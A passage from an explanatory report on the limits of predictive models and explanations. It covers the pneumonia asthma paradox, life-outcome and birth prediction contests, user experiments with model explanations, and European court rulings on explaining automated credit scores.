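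Each term averages zero across the patients, so a value above zero raises the predicted risk and a value below zero lowers it. The graph for age is at −0.27 for patients under 50 and reaches +0.35 at age 86. If a patient's other terms cancel out and the baseline risk is 10%, these values change the predicted risk to 7.8% and 13.6%. Asthma is a yes-or-no feature, so its graph has only two levels, and the level for patients with asthma is below zero. A doctor can see at once from the graph that the model lowers the predicted risk for patients with asthma, which is odd.

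According to Caruana and colleagues, hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. The 46 features cover medical history, a physical examination, laboratory tests and a chest X-ray, but not treatment or how long the patient waited to seek it. The earlier medical example had the same problem with missing data on smoking.

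| | Share in intensive care | Deaths in intensive care | Deaths in ordinary care | Deaths overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 90% | 5% | 20% | 6.5% |
| No asthma | 10% | 3% | 12% | 11.1% |

Patients with asthma do worse in either kind of care but better overall. A model without data on treatment can learn only from the overall outcomes. Those outcomes and the model's graph could be exactly the same if asthma really did protect people, whatever their treatment. The reason for the pattern therefore had to come from outside the model. Caruana and colleagues state this reason as a fact and don't describe how anyone confirmed it. The features also can't show how much of the difference is due to intensive care and how much to arriving early.

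An analyst can easily correct the model by deleting the asthma term or redrawing its graph above zero, but choosing the right height for the new graph is harder. The right height depends on how many patients with asthma would die without the extra care, and Caruana points out that collecting that data would be unethical.

Whether the original graph needs correcting depends on its use. In a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana called the uncorrected model a good one for health insurers. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care, and patients with asthma do die less often under that care. A hospital deciding which patients to admit can't use the same prediction, because its decision determines what care the patient gets.

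### Other patterns in hospital data

The graphs also showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that earlier and more aggressive treatment was again the cause, but left it to others to investigate. By 2022, Caruana's list of such patterns also included heart disease and an obstructed airway.

Some oddities have several plausible explanations. The predicted risk jumps at about age 67 and again at about 86. The first jump might reflect retirement, which can change people's activity and health insurance. The second might mean that doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or it might be an error in the model, which was trained on fewer patients of that age. Caruana later advised being wary of jumps at round numbers, because they almost always come from human behaviour or policy.

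In another case, the curve for heart rate had a strange shape, and the researchers could look for an explanation in the data. They found no patient with a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Whoever prepared the data had apparently entered both normal and unmeasured rates as zero, and 91% of patients had a zero.

Adding features did not remove the need for outside knowledge. Caruana and colleagues built a second model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving, using 3,956 features and records of 195,901 patients. A few recent outpatient visits raised the predicted risk, but 100 to 200 visits in a year lowered it. The researchers explained that many patients in the second group were on dialysis and saw hospital staff once or twice a week. They left it to experts to infer causes from the model's graphs.

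### Four inputs against thousands

Social scientists have tested more directly whether extra inputs help. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, which used a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000. Interviewers had questioned parents, teachers and children, tested the children and visited their homes. This produced 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering birth to age nine. The organisers asked 160 teams to use these variables to predict six outcomes at age 15. They gave the teams the outcomes for half the families and kept the rest for testing.

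The organisers scored each model by

R² = 1 − (model's squared error)/(squared error of predicting the average for everyone)

so a perfect model gets 1 and a model no better than the average gets 0. Salganik and Edin (2024), in *The unpredictability of life outcomes*, list the best scores.

| Outcome at age 15 | Best R² |
|---|---|
| Family's material hardship, such as being unable to afford food | 0.23 |
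| Child's grade point average | 0.19 |
| Child's grit (passion and perseverance), eviction, parent's layoff, parent's job training | 0.03 to 0.06 |

With an R² of 0.19, a model's typical error is only 10% smaller than the error from predicting the average grade for every child.

The scores for yes-or-no outcomes are harder to interpret. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* reports that only 6% of the families in the training data were evicted, while 21% of parents were laid off, and warns that R² is hard to compare across such outcomes. Suppose a model split families into two equal groups with eviction rates of 2% and 10%. A housing charity would find this useful, but the R² would be only 0.0016/0.0564, or about 0.03. A model with a low R² can't predict which families will be evicted, but it may still separate high-risk groups from low-risk ones.

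The organisers also fitted simple regressions with four predictors chosen by an expert. Three were the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status when the child was born. The fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured when the child was nine. The best of the 160 models were only slightly better than these regressions, and many were worse. One team won for three of the outcomes, including grades. Salganik told Maffeo and Rudin in an interview that it was "basically impossible" to understand how that team's model worked from the paper describing it.

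The four-predictor regression leaves most of the variation in grades unexplained, but so does the best model with access to 12,942 variables. Having few inputs was therefore not the main obstacle to prediction here. The other variables may still matter in children's lives, even though they improved prediction only slightly. A child's school performance at nine may already reflect many of them, and 2,121 training families are too few to learn the separate effects of thousands of variables. Salganik told Maffeo and Rudin that he doubted a "13,001st variable" would make a huge difference, but he was unsure what effect adding many more families would have.

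The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the truth, and the models mostly failed on the same children. Salganik and colleagues note that researchers had already published more than 750 articles based on these data. They suggest that social scientists may understand less than they thought, that understanding may not require accurate prediction, or that existing theories may be correct but fail to explain why lives are hard to predict.

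The six outcomes might have been an unlucky choice, so Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, used the same study to predict 484 outcomes, with up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03. They also fitted a regression for each outcome using only the feature most closely related to it. The median gain from the more complex procedure was 0.01, and for 31% of outcomes the single-feature regression did better.

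Some outcomes were much easier to predict. For a teenager's height, the best procedure searched more than 15,000 inputs and reached 0.62, while sex alone gave 0.33. When Cantrell and colleagues added the child's height percentile at nine, the two inputs together also reached 0.62, because a child's height at nine strongly predicts height at 15.

### Interviews with the families

To find out why the predictions failed, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) held 114 interviews with members of 40 of the families. They report the results in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. (Ian Lundberg, a sociologist, is not the Lundberg who helped develop SHAP.) They chose mainly children whose grades were much higher or lower than the best model had predicted, along with some whose grades it had predicted well. The person leading each interview did not know the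 child's predicted or actual grades.

Lundberg and colleagues divide a model's average squared error into two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

They call the first part irreducible error. It measures how much outcomes vary among people with identical features. The second part, learning error, measures how far the model's prediction is from the true average for those people. If 90% of loan applicants with a job and no debt repay but the model predicts 0.80 for them, the average squared error is 0.10, of which 0.09 is irreducible and 0.01 is learning error.

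The parents of one girl, Bella (a pseudonym), had both finished high school, married soon after her birth and had steady jobs. The model predicted a grade point average of 3.06 on a scale from 1 to 4, but at 15 she reported 1.50, and she later dropped out of school. The interviewers learned that her father had died unexpectedly after the survey when she was nine. Her mother became depressed, and Bella was left largely without a parent's support. No model could have used the death, because it happened after the survey team collected the inputs.

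Prediction error is irreducible only relative to a given set of features. If researchers had surveyed the family again when Bella was 14, they could have recorded her father's death and perhaps made a better prediction, but they would have been predicting one year ahead instead of six. Even then, the prediction might have been wrong, since some children who lose a parent keep up their grades. Lundberg and colleagues say only that the death may explain Bella's grades, and an interview about one life can't show what her grades would have been if her father had lived.

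Data on more families would reduce learning error but not irreducible error. Adding features would reduce irreducible error but could increase learning error, because the model would have more effects to estimate from the same number of families. Even if an expert cut the 12,942 variables to 1,000 and allowed only effects of single variables and pairs, the model would still have 500,500 possible effects to estimate from 2,121 families.

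Interviewers learned that one boy had a wealthy mentor from another state and that another had a landlord who built him a gym in the basement. Each detail seemed important to one child, but few other children would have had anything similar, so the interviews did not produce a short list of questions that the survey should have asked. Lundberg and colleagues did not estimate how much of the total error was irreducible, or report how often such events also occurred in the families whose children the model predicted well.

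### Predicting births from national records

*Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer contest in the Netherlands that gave researchers far more data. In it, 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. In addition to a survey, some teams could use government registers covering the whole population, with decades of data on income, education, work, housing and family ties. The survey was much smaller, but it covered things the registers did not, such as whether people wanted a child.

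The contest used the F1 score, which combines recall and precision. Recall is the percentage the model identified of the people who had a child, and precision is the percentage of the people it identified who actually had one. F1 is 1 when both are 100%.

| | Survey | Registers |
|---|---|---|
| People in the training data | 987 | About 4 million |
| Recall of the best model | 66% | 64% |
| Precision of the best model | 91% | 55% |
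| Best F1 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Estimated highest possible F1 | 0.86–0.94 | 0.88–0.96 |

The two F1 scores are not directly comparable because births were more common in the survey sample. When Sivak and colleagues adjusted for this, the survey model's score fell to 0.63, still slightly above the register model's 0.59. The survey test included only 395 people, so the difference could be due to chance. When both models were tested on the same people, which is a fairer comparison, the register model had the larger squared error.

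Much of the survey's advantage came from asking people about their plans. A regression using only whether and when they intended to have a child scored 0.64, and 62% of the submitted models did not beat it. When the researchers removed these answers from two of the survey models, the other variables could not make up for the loss.

Large models did not predict better from the registers. One team used life2vec, a neural network trained on sequences of life events, and another fine-tuned a language model on life histories written out as text. Both scored 0.57, slightly below the 0.59 of a more conventional ensemble of decision trees. That ensemble improved little when trained on more than about 100,000 people. The five best register models all missed the same 21% of people who had a child.

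Sivak and colleagues also estimated how well any model could do, given the role of chance in reproduction. They simulated people who differed only in age, whether they had a partner and whether they wanted a child, and who always acted on their wishes. Conception, miscarriage and contraceptive failure occurred at random, at rates based on medical research and estimates of unplanned births. A model given all three characteristics could not reach a perfect F1 score of 1. Its score depended mainly on how many births the researchers attributed to failed contraception. In the Netherlands, about 17% of births are unplanned, but nobody knows how many of these result from contraceptive failure.

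The best survey model scores below even the lower estimate of 0.86. Missing information, imperfect methods and chance in other parts of life, such as a job loss or a separation, could all contribute to the gap. Adding the register model's predictions to the survey model raised its F1 slightly, from 0.63 to 0.68, among people for whom both sources were available.

By 2026, richer inputs had improved predictions when they recorded something directly relevant, such as a wish to have children, but much more data had not brought the best models close to the estimated ceiling. The Dutch contest ended in October 2024, so it did not test later AI models. Cantrell and colleagues also left out newer models pretrained on many kinds of tables, and say it is an open question how well those models would perform on such data.

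### Poor measurement or chance

Low scores might also reflect bad data. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review of research on prediction, describes the outcomes in the Fragile Families Challenge as "sparse and noisy". All six outcomes came from what people reported about themselves or their families. On this view, lives could be more predictable than the contest suggests, and better surveys would show it.

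Some of the interviews support this objection.

| Child | Predicted grades | Actual grades | What the interviewers learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hennessey | 2.71 | 1.25 | She and her mother fought physically, and her mother sometimes threw her out |
| Charles | 3.15 | 1.75 | He took online classes in the basement that term and often played video games |
| Lola | 3.04 | 3.75 | A neighbour, her grandparents and an aunt supported her and her mother |
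| Bella | 3.06 | 1.50 | Her father died after the survey at age nine |

Hennessey is the clearest case of poor measurement. In the survey at age nine, she said she felt "not very close" to her mother, the most negative of four possible answers. Other children who gave that answer probably had much milder problems, but the model received the same input for all of them. For Charles, the problem was partly that the outcome covered only one term. His grades really were low that term, but they recovered once his mother stopped him working in the basement, so an average over several years would have been closer to the prediction.

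The survey had not measured Lola's network of relatives and neighbours, so better wording of the existing questions would not have helped, though new questions might have. Neither would have been enough for Bella, because her father died after the questions were asked.

Errors in the reported grades are also unlikely to explain most of the low score. If a fifth of the variation in reported grades were random error, no model could score above 0.80, and a score of 0.19 on the reported grades would correspond to about 0.24 on the true ones. Misreporting could explain the whole shortfall only if about four-fifths of the variation were error.

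Some of the outcomes in Cantrell and colleagues' study combine answers to several questions, which should cancel out part of the random error. These outcomes were easier to predict, as the objection implies, but their median R² was only 0.06, compared with 0.02 for the others. The Dutch registers record births with very little error, yet the best model that used them missed 36% of the people who had a child.

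The remaining errors may not be due to chance, even if misreporting is not the main cause. Lola's relatives were already helping her before she turned nine, and a longer survey could have included questions about them. The death of Bella's father surprised his family, but the interviews can't establish whether a medical examination years earlier would have revealed a risk.

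## Experiments on what people learn from models with few inputs

The pneumonia researchers noticed the odd asthma rule because they could read it and knew enough medicine to doubt it. Other people might read the same rule and see nothing wrong. Several experiments have tested whether a short, visible rule helps people notice what a model leaves out.

### Apartment prices from two features or eight

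Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that offers short paid tasks. Participants estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for, with help from a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as the number of bedrooms and the distance to the subway. The model used either all eight or only two, and the researchers either displayed its coefficients or hid them. The two-feature model was

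price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The first three experiments had the following groups.

| Group | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, coefficients visible | 248 | 150 | 202 |
| Eight features, coefficients visible | 247 | 150 | 200 |
| Two features, coefficients hidden | 247 | 147 | 202 |
| Eight features, coefficients hidden | 256 | 151 | 198 |
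| No model | 252 | 152 | |
| Eight features, hidden, labelled "Human Expert" | | | 197 |

Both models explained 82% of the variation in prices. The researchers rounded the predictions to the nearest $100,000 and chose ordinary apartments for which the two models' rounded predictions matched, so the groups differed only in how the model was presented to them. In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments and learned their true prices. For each of twelve new apartments, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and estimated the price themselves.

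People who saw the two-feature model's coefficients were the best at guessing its predictions. Seeing the coefficients helped only when there were few of them. The group that saw all eight coefficients did worse than the other groups on average, even though two of those groups saw none.

People who knew the short rule did not follow it more closely. On the ten ordinary apartments, their estimates were about as far from the model's predictions as those of people with the hidden eight-feature model. Their errors were smaller than those of people without a model but larger than the model's, so they would have done better to follow it. Experiment 2 repeated the study with prices cut to a tenth, close to the American median, and got the same results.

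### One bedroom and three bathrooms

The last two apartments in the test were unusual. One was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model predicted $1.19 million. The researchers invented the other, which had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. Both models predicted about $1.5 million for it.

| 726-square-foot apartment | Calculation (thousands of dollars) | Prediction |
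|---|---|---|
| One bathroom | 350 + 726 − 260 | $816,000 |
| Three bathrooms | 1,050 + 726 − 260 | $1,516,000 |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the error to the models not including the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. The two-feature model does not use the number of bedrooms. The eight-feature model does, but it adds up separate effects with no interactions between them, so it cannot value a third bathroom less when there is only one bedroom. Someone who has memorised the two-feature formula can calculate the predicted price of $1,516,000 exactly, but to recognise that it is absurd, she has to look at the apartment and know something about homes.

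Every participant could see the number of bedrooms, but showing people the model's coefficients made them slightly worse at taking that number into account. For the invented apartment, people who saw coefficients stayed closer to the model's prediction than people who did not (p = 0.003, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large about three times in a thousand). The result was the same in Experiment 2. The effect was small. The published statistics imply a gap of about $37,000 on a prediction of $1.5 million in the first experiment, and about $7,000 on $150,000 in the second. The prediction itself also influenced people. In the first experiment, all four groups with a model gave higher estimates for the unusual apartments than the group without one.

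The results for the real two-bathroom apartment are less clear. Showing people the model's coefficients did not significantly change how far their estimates were from its prediction, but in an unplanned analysis, people who saw the coefficients gave estimates further from the true price. These findings are hard to reconcile, because an estimate that lies between the true price and the prediction should get closer to one as it moves away from the other.

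### Pointing out the unusual apartments

In Experiment 3, participants estimated all twelve prices before they heard about the model, then saw its predictions and revised their estimates. The researchers measured the weight each person gave to the model's advice:

weight of advice = |revised estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

The weight is 0 for someone who ignores the model's prediction, 0.5 for someone who moves halfway toward it and 1 for someone who adopts it. It did not differ significantly between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one, or between the hidden model and the supposed human expert. This time, seeing the coefficients also did not make people worse at correcting the unusual predictions. Perhaps people looked more carefully at each apartment when they had to price it on their own.

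A trial version of this experiment suggests that people readily absorb a short rule. Before seeing the model's predictions for new apartments, participants who had seen the two-feature formula on earlier ones made estimates that were closer to those predictions.

Experiment 4 tested whether seeing coefficients distracts people from the apartment itself. Its 800 participants all used the two-feature model, in four groups of about 200. Two groups saw the coefficients and two did not, and one group in each pair also saw a warning in red that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The unusual apartments were the 726-square-foot one and a stranger one with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, which the model priced at $1.14 million.

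Without the warning, people again stayed closer to the model's excessive predictions if they saw the coefficients (p < 0.001 for both apartments). The warning moved people further from those predictions, and among those who received it, seeing the coefficients made no significant difference (p = 0.996 for the larger apartment and p = 0.10 for the smaller one). The overall pattern supports the idea that coefficients draw attention away from the case, though the evidence from the smaller apartment is weaker.

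The researchers could write this warning because they had found the model's weakness by reading its coefficients, so a visible rule did help someone who was looking for faults. They suggest training a second model to flag unusual cases automatically. It would flag a home with three bathrooms and one bedroom, since both numbers are on file, but not a leaking roof that nobody has recorded.

### Reading more into an explanation than it states

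People can also misunderstand what an explanation covers. Xuan, Small and colleagues tested this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* with 200 people in the United Kingdom, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The participants saw explanations of a model that labelled patients as at high or low risk of a chronic disease. The model was a logistic regression with seven medical features for 101 participants and a decision tree that used only three for the other 99.

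Each participant saw four kinds of explanation: a chart of how important each feature was overall, a map of how the prediction changed with two features, a counterfactual, and the complete model. For each explanation, they judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to determine whether one statement was true, but not the other. For example, the importance chart shows how much the model relies on body mass index (BMI) and insulin, but not whether raising them would raise the predicted risk. A counterfactual that changes glucose and BMI does not show that they are the two most influential features.

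| Explanation | Correct about what it states | Correct about what it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Map of two features | 85% | About 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | About 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| Complete model | 50% | About 27% |

The three approximate figures follow from the study's regression coefficients. Random guessing among three answers would be right a third of the time. Participants understood the map and the importance chart best, but were also most likely to read into them information they did not contain. Participants who did better on questions about what the explanations stated did not do significantly better on questions about what was missing. With the importance chart and the complete model, those who wrongly thought they could infer the missing information were more confident than those who recognised that they could not.

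Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easy to understand are also more misleading. But participants may just have disliked the answer "cannot infer". They chose it for an average of 1.9 of the eight statements, although it was correct for four. Based on the scores, they seem to have chosen it for about 28% of the statements that the explanations left open and 19% of those that the explanations settled. A confusing explanation might lead people to choose "cannot infer" more often without making them more aware of the explanation's limits, which could account for part of the 39% for counterfactuals.

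One item is also questionable because the question, rather than the explanation, lacked information needed to answer it. People who had the complete logistic formula had to judge whether raising blood pressure and BMI would lower the predicted risk, but the question didn't specify how much each measurement would rise. The researchers counted "cannot infer" as correct, although the formula gives an answer once those amounts are known.

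Xuan and colleagues doubt that listing an explanation's limits would be enough, because every explanation leaves out so much. They suggest combining explanations that fill each other's gaps, but they tested neither approach.

### Telling people about the limits

In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) tested a short statement of limits. Participants imagined advising a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. An AI system had predicted that he earned less than £30,000. Some participants also saw counterfactuals for nine features. One stated that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

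In the first experiment, with 93 people, those who saw the counterfactuals were more willing to recommend such changes to Tom than those who saw only the prediction. However, they were not significantly more likely to think that the features were correlated with higher salaries. The counterfactuals seem to have changed people's beliefs about what causes a high salary, even though the system had only learned correlations.

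The second experiment divided 271 people into six groups of about 45. Half the groups read a note explaining that correlation is not causation. For people who saw counterfactuals, the note added that the explanations described correlations and did not show what raises salaries. The note lowered these people's willingness to recommend the changes (p = 0.01) to about the level of people who had seen only the prediction.

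A brief note can therefore correct a specific misreading. But this note addressed the exact mistake the researchers were measuring, and they reminded people of it just before the questions. The experiment also did not test whether such a note helps people notice wrong predictions.

In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) measured how much people relied on an AI system when they knew which input it lacked. The 752 participants acted as hiring managers and received advice from a language model. A formula decided whether each candidate was a good hire, with weights of 1 for education, 1.2 for experience and 1.5 for personality fit. The AI never received personality fit, the most important of the three. Participants saw personality fit only for the last 20 of the 40 candidates, and the researchers told them all that the AI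 still lacked it. One group saw only the AI's recommendations, while the other two also saw a short or long account of its reasoning.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, first 20 candidates | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, next 20 candidates | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy, in percentage points | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

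All three groups made good use of the extra information. But seeing the AI's reasoning made people agree with the AI more often, even though they knew what it had missed, and their accuracy improved less. The difference between 18.2 and 15.0 points is about 0.6 of a correct decision in twenty. Some of that difference may arise because they started out more accurate. Chen and colleagues report that the reasoning made people slightly more accurate when they had the same information as the AI. Because everyone was told about the missing feature, the experiment cannot show how much telling them helped.

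Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, hypothesize that people underuse what they know because they average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weights in every case, whether or not they know something the algorithm doesn't. Someone who always goes halfway between the two predictions would do so even for the one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. If the hypothesis is right, people need to know both that an input is missing and when it matters.

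### Showing people where a model may be wrong

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) describes a test of more specific guidance, in which 421 people estimated the prices of houses in Ames, Iowa, first alone and then with a model's prediction. The researchers relabeled two of the six features "Feature X" and "Feature Y" so that people could not easily interpret them. One model used all six features, and the other used only the four that people could understand. The researchers added noise to the first model's inputs to make the two models about equally accurate.

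With the six-feature model, people's average error fell by 5.96 percentage points without an explanation and by 5.88 points with SHAP values, so SHAP values made essentially no difference. The error fell by 6.94 points when the researchers also highlighted the features that gave the model information people lacked. With the four-feature model, the error fell by only 5.31 points with highlighting, compared with about 6.3 points in the other two groups, as calculated from the published averages. Highlighting therefore helped with the six-feature model but may have done harm with the four-feature model, which had less information to add to what people knew.

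Another option is to display the model's confidence. According to *Engaging with AI* (2025), written and visual explanations did not significantly improve people's ability to follow correct suggestions and reject wrong ones. Displaying the AI's confidence did help, though people still followed some wrong suggestions. Like an explanation, a confidence score based only on the features can't distinguish between applicants with identical records.

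People may find errors more easily when they can check the model's inputs. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments with models that reduce an email or a bird photograph to six yes-or-no concepts, such as "time pressure" or "striped chest", and predict from those alone. Across two studies, 705 participants had to spot fraudulent emails or tell two species of sparrow apart. Each person judged ten items, and the model was right about eight of them.

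| Help from the model | Emails judged correctly | Birds judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Prediction only | 81% | 79% |
| Prediction and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Prediction and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

People who saw the concepts were not significantly more accurate overall than people who saw only the prediction. But when the model was wrong about an email, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the prediction (p = 0.047). The opposite happened with the three-bathroom apartment. One possible reason is that people could compare the concepts with the email and find a mistaken input, whereas the apartment model had correct inputs and a faulty rule. The email result is only just significant, though, and the bird study found no significant difference of this kind.

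About a third of the people who could change the concepts never did. In the bird study, those who did were right 86% of the time, significantly more often than people who saw only the prediction. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that people who chose to change concepts may have been more motivated, but doubt that this explains the whole difference.

### From paid volunteers to real decisions

Most of these experiments used members of the public, who had little at stake. The apartment studies paid participants $1.00 to $2.50 regardless of accuracy, and the hiring study paid 7.5 cents for each correct decision. Tešić and Hahn's sessions lasted about eight minutes. A loan officer who sees thousands of applications and later learns who defaulted might discover a model's weak points or stop reading its explanations. Chen and colleagues suggest that experts could resist an AI system's advice because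 they trust their own knowledge, or accept it more readily because it uses the jargon of their field.

The researchers also controlled how often the models made mistakes, with wrong predictions for two of the ten emails or birds. The two strange apartments in the first experiment always came last. Participants received no feedback during these tests, so they could not learn from their errors. The results therefore don't show how well people would detect rare mistakes over months of work.

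The apartment experiments tested whether people understood a model's rule, but not whether they understood the reason for choosing that model. People with the two-feature model could also see six facts about each apartment that the model didn't use, and they were not told that a model using all eight was no more accurate. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that some participants therefore thought the model was too simple, and that telling them about its accuracy might have changed how they saw it.

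The hiring experiment also gave participants an advantage that users of a real model often lack. The researchers had removed personality fit themselves, so they could tell participants what was missing and provide it for every candidate. A bank may not know which unmeasured variable matters for an applicant, in which case it could not name that variable in a warning.

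## Rulings and rules on what people must be told

Courts and lawmakers have to decide what a company must tell the people it turns away without having a complete explanation of the model. Court rulings show how much explanation a legal system accepts as enough after two sides have argued over an actual refusal, though they don't settle how models work.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

The leading European ruling is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), decided in 2025 by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman whom the judgment calls CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy.

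The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people in CK's position a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The company sent her a score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It claimed anything further was a trade secret.

In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that CK could not tell from this how the company had arrived at her score. For example, suppose an agency awards up to ten points for age and up to ten for address, and weights them equally. A customer with 13 points might have 4 for her age and 9 for her address, or the reverse, and the description "equal weighting" would be true either way.

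The ruling became final, but the company told CK nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, declined to act. CK then went to the Administrative Court in Vienna. The court saw signs that the information the company had sent her was vague and, more seriously, contradicted the assessment behind the refusal. The information suggested that her credit standing was very good, but the assessment had found that she could not be relied on to pay €10 a month.

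The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the company should disclose. The expert's list included

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex,
- the mathematical formula,
- the value CK received for each factor, and
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value (all ages from 25 to 34, say).

The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's score, so that she could check the answer. Together, the expert's requests amount to the entire rule and the means to test it.

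### What the Court required

The CJEU held that a person in CK's position can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because most people could not follow either. The company can't use its system's complexity as an excuse for explaining nothing. The Court reasoned that the right exists so that people can give their view of an automated decision and contest it, which they can't do without knowing the reasons.

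The Court's one concrete suggestion in the judgment is that, for profiling of this kind, a national court could find it sufficient for the company to tell the person how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, though the Court did not use the term or specify which differences the company should describe.

The Court gave CK fewer ways to check the answer than the expert had. She has a right to see her data and the credit profile the operator received, and the company must explain why that profile differed from the result it had sent her. But if a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person sees. An Austrian law had ruled out access, as a general rule, where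 it would endanger a trade secret. The Court held that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

The right therefore covers part of the first of the four questions, how the rule treated one person. It does not cover why the company chose this model or why people like CK miss payments. The Court's objection to formulas also hardly applies to a very small model. It rejected *complex* formulas because people can't understand them, and most people could understand the four-row loan table. A bank that used such a table could probably comply by sending applicants the table with their row marked.

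*Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on the judgment, notes that the Court does not decide the dispute itself. The Court left that to the court in Vienna.

### After the judgment

Twelve days later, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for financial service providers. It warned that a general description of a scoring method would probably not be enough, that each answer had to address the individual case, and that it could fine companies that did not comply.

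Credit agencies also argued that they only calculate scores and leave the decisions to their customers. The CJEU had largely ruled out this defence in December 2023, in a case about the German agency Schufa. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score draws strongly on it. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* describes how an Austrian court applied this reasoning to an agency that had denied making any automated decisions.

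In June 2026 Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), applied this condition to the case of a man who had asked a credit agency for his data in April 2021. A mail-order company had looked up his score two years before he asked. A lower court found that a poor score could lead the company's system to stop a customer from paying by invoice or instalments, and it ordered the agency to give him an explanation. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned the order because the lower court had not established that anyone had made a decision about this man, and the possibility that the score had harmed him was not enough. More than five years after his first request, the courts had still not decided whether he had a right to an explanation.

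In November 2025, a court in Wiesbaden, Germany, ruled for a consumer who had been unable to get a loan, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. The court ordered the credit agency Schufa to explain which factors had produced the consumer's score of 85.96% and how they were weighted. In October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice sent four disputes about Schufa's disclosures back to Dresden for a new hearing, n-tv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reports. According to Nicolas (2026) in *SCHUFA-Urteil*, the test is whether a company's decision about a contract depends decisively on the score.

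A person who wants to understand a low score before she applies for anything therefore has a weak claim under this provision. After a refusal, she needs evidence of how much the score counted, which is in the company's files.

### Scores from an address, an age and a sex

Campaigners have complained for years that Austrian credit scores are based on very little data. The main complainant is noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna chaired by the lawyer Max Schrems, and its main target is the credit agency CRIF. Because noyb is suing CRIF, its findings warrant some caution.

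In the first case, an electricity supplier had refused a man. According to noyb, his CRIF score was 446 on a scale from 250 to 700, yet CRIF told him that it stored no data about him. noyb's *Data voodoo* (2021) reports the data protection authority's decision. CRIF had calculated the score from his address, gender, name and date of birth, without any record of how he paid his bills. The authority ordered CRIF to explain the score, although CRIF could keep the program's exact logic secret. The decision was not yet final, and noyb expected both sides to appeal.

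One score does not show how other people are scored, so noyb later asked for volunteers. More than 2,400 people requested their data from CRIF and gave it to noyb, whose *Over 40,000 CRIF queries* (2025) analyses more than 28,000 of the scores.

| Group | Average score |
|---|---|
| Women | 547 |
| Men | 522 |
| Vienna | 523 |
| Graz | 519 |
| Linz | 513 |
| Rest of Austria | 530 |

Scores also rose by about 2.6 points for each year of age, so a 60-year-old scored on average 78 points more than a 30-year-old. That is three times the gap between women and men. CRIF had payment records, mostly from debt collectors, for only about 10% of people in Austria.

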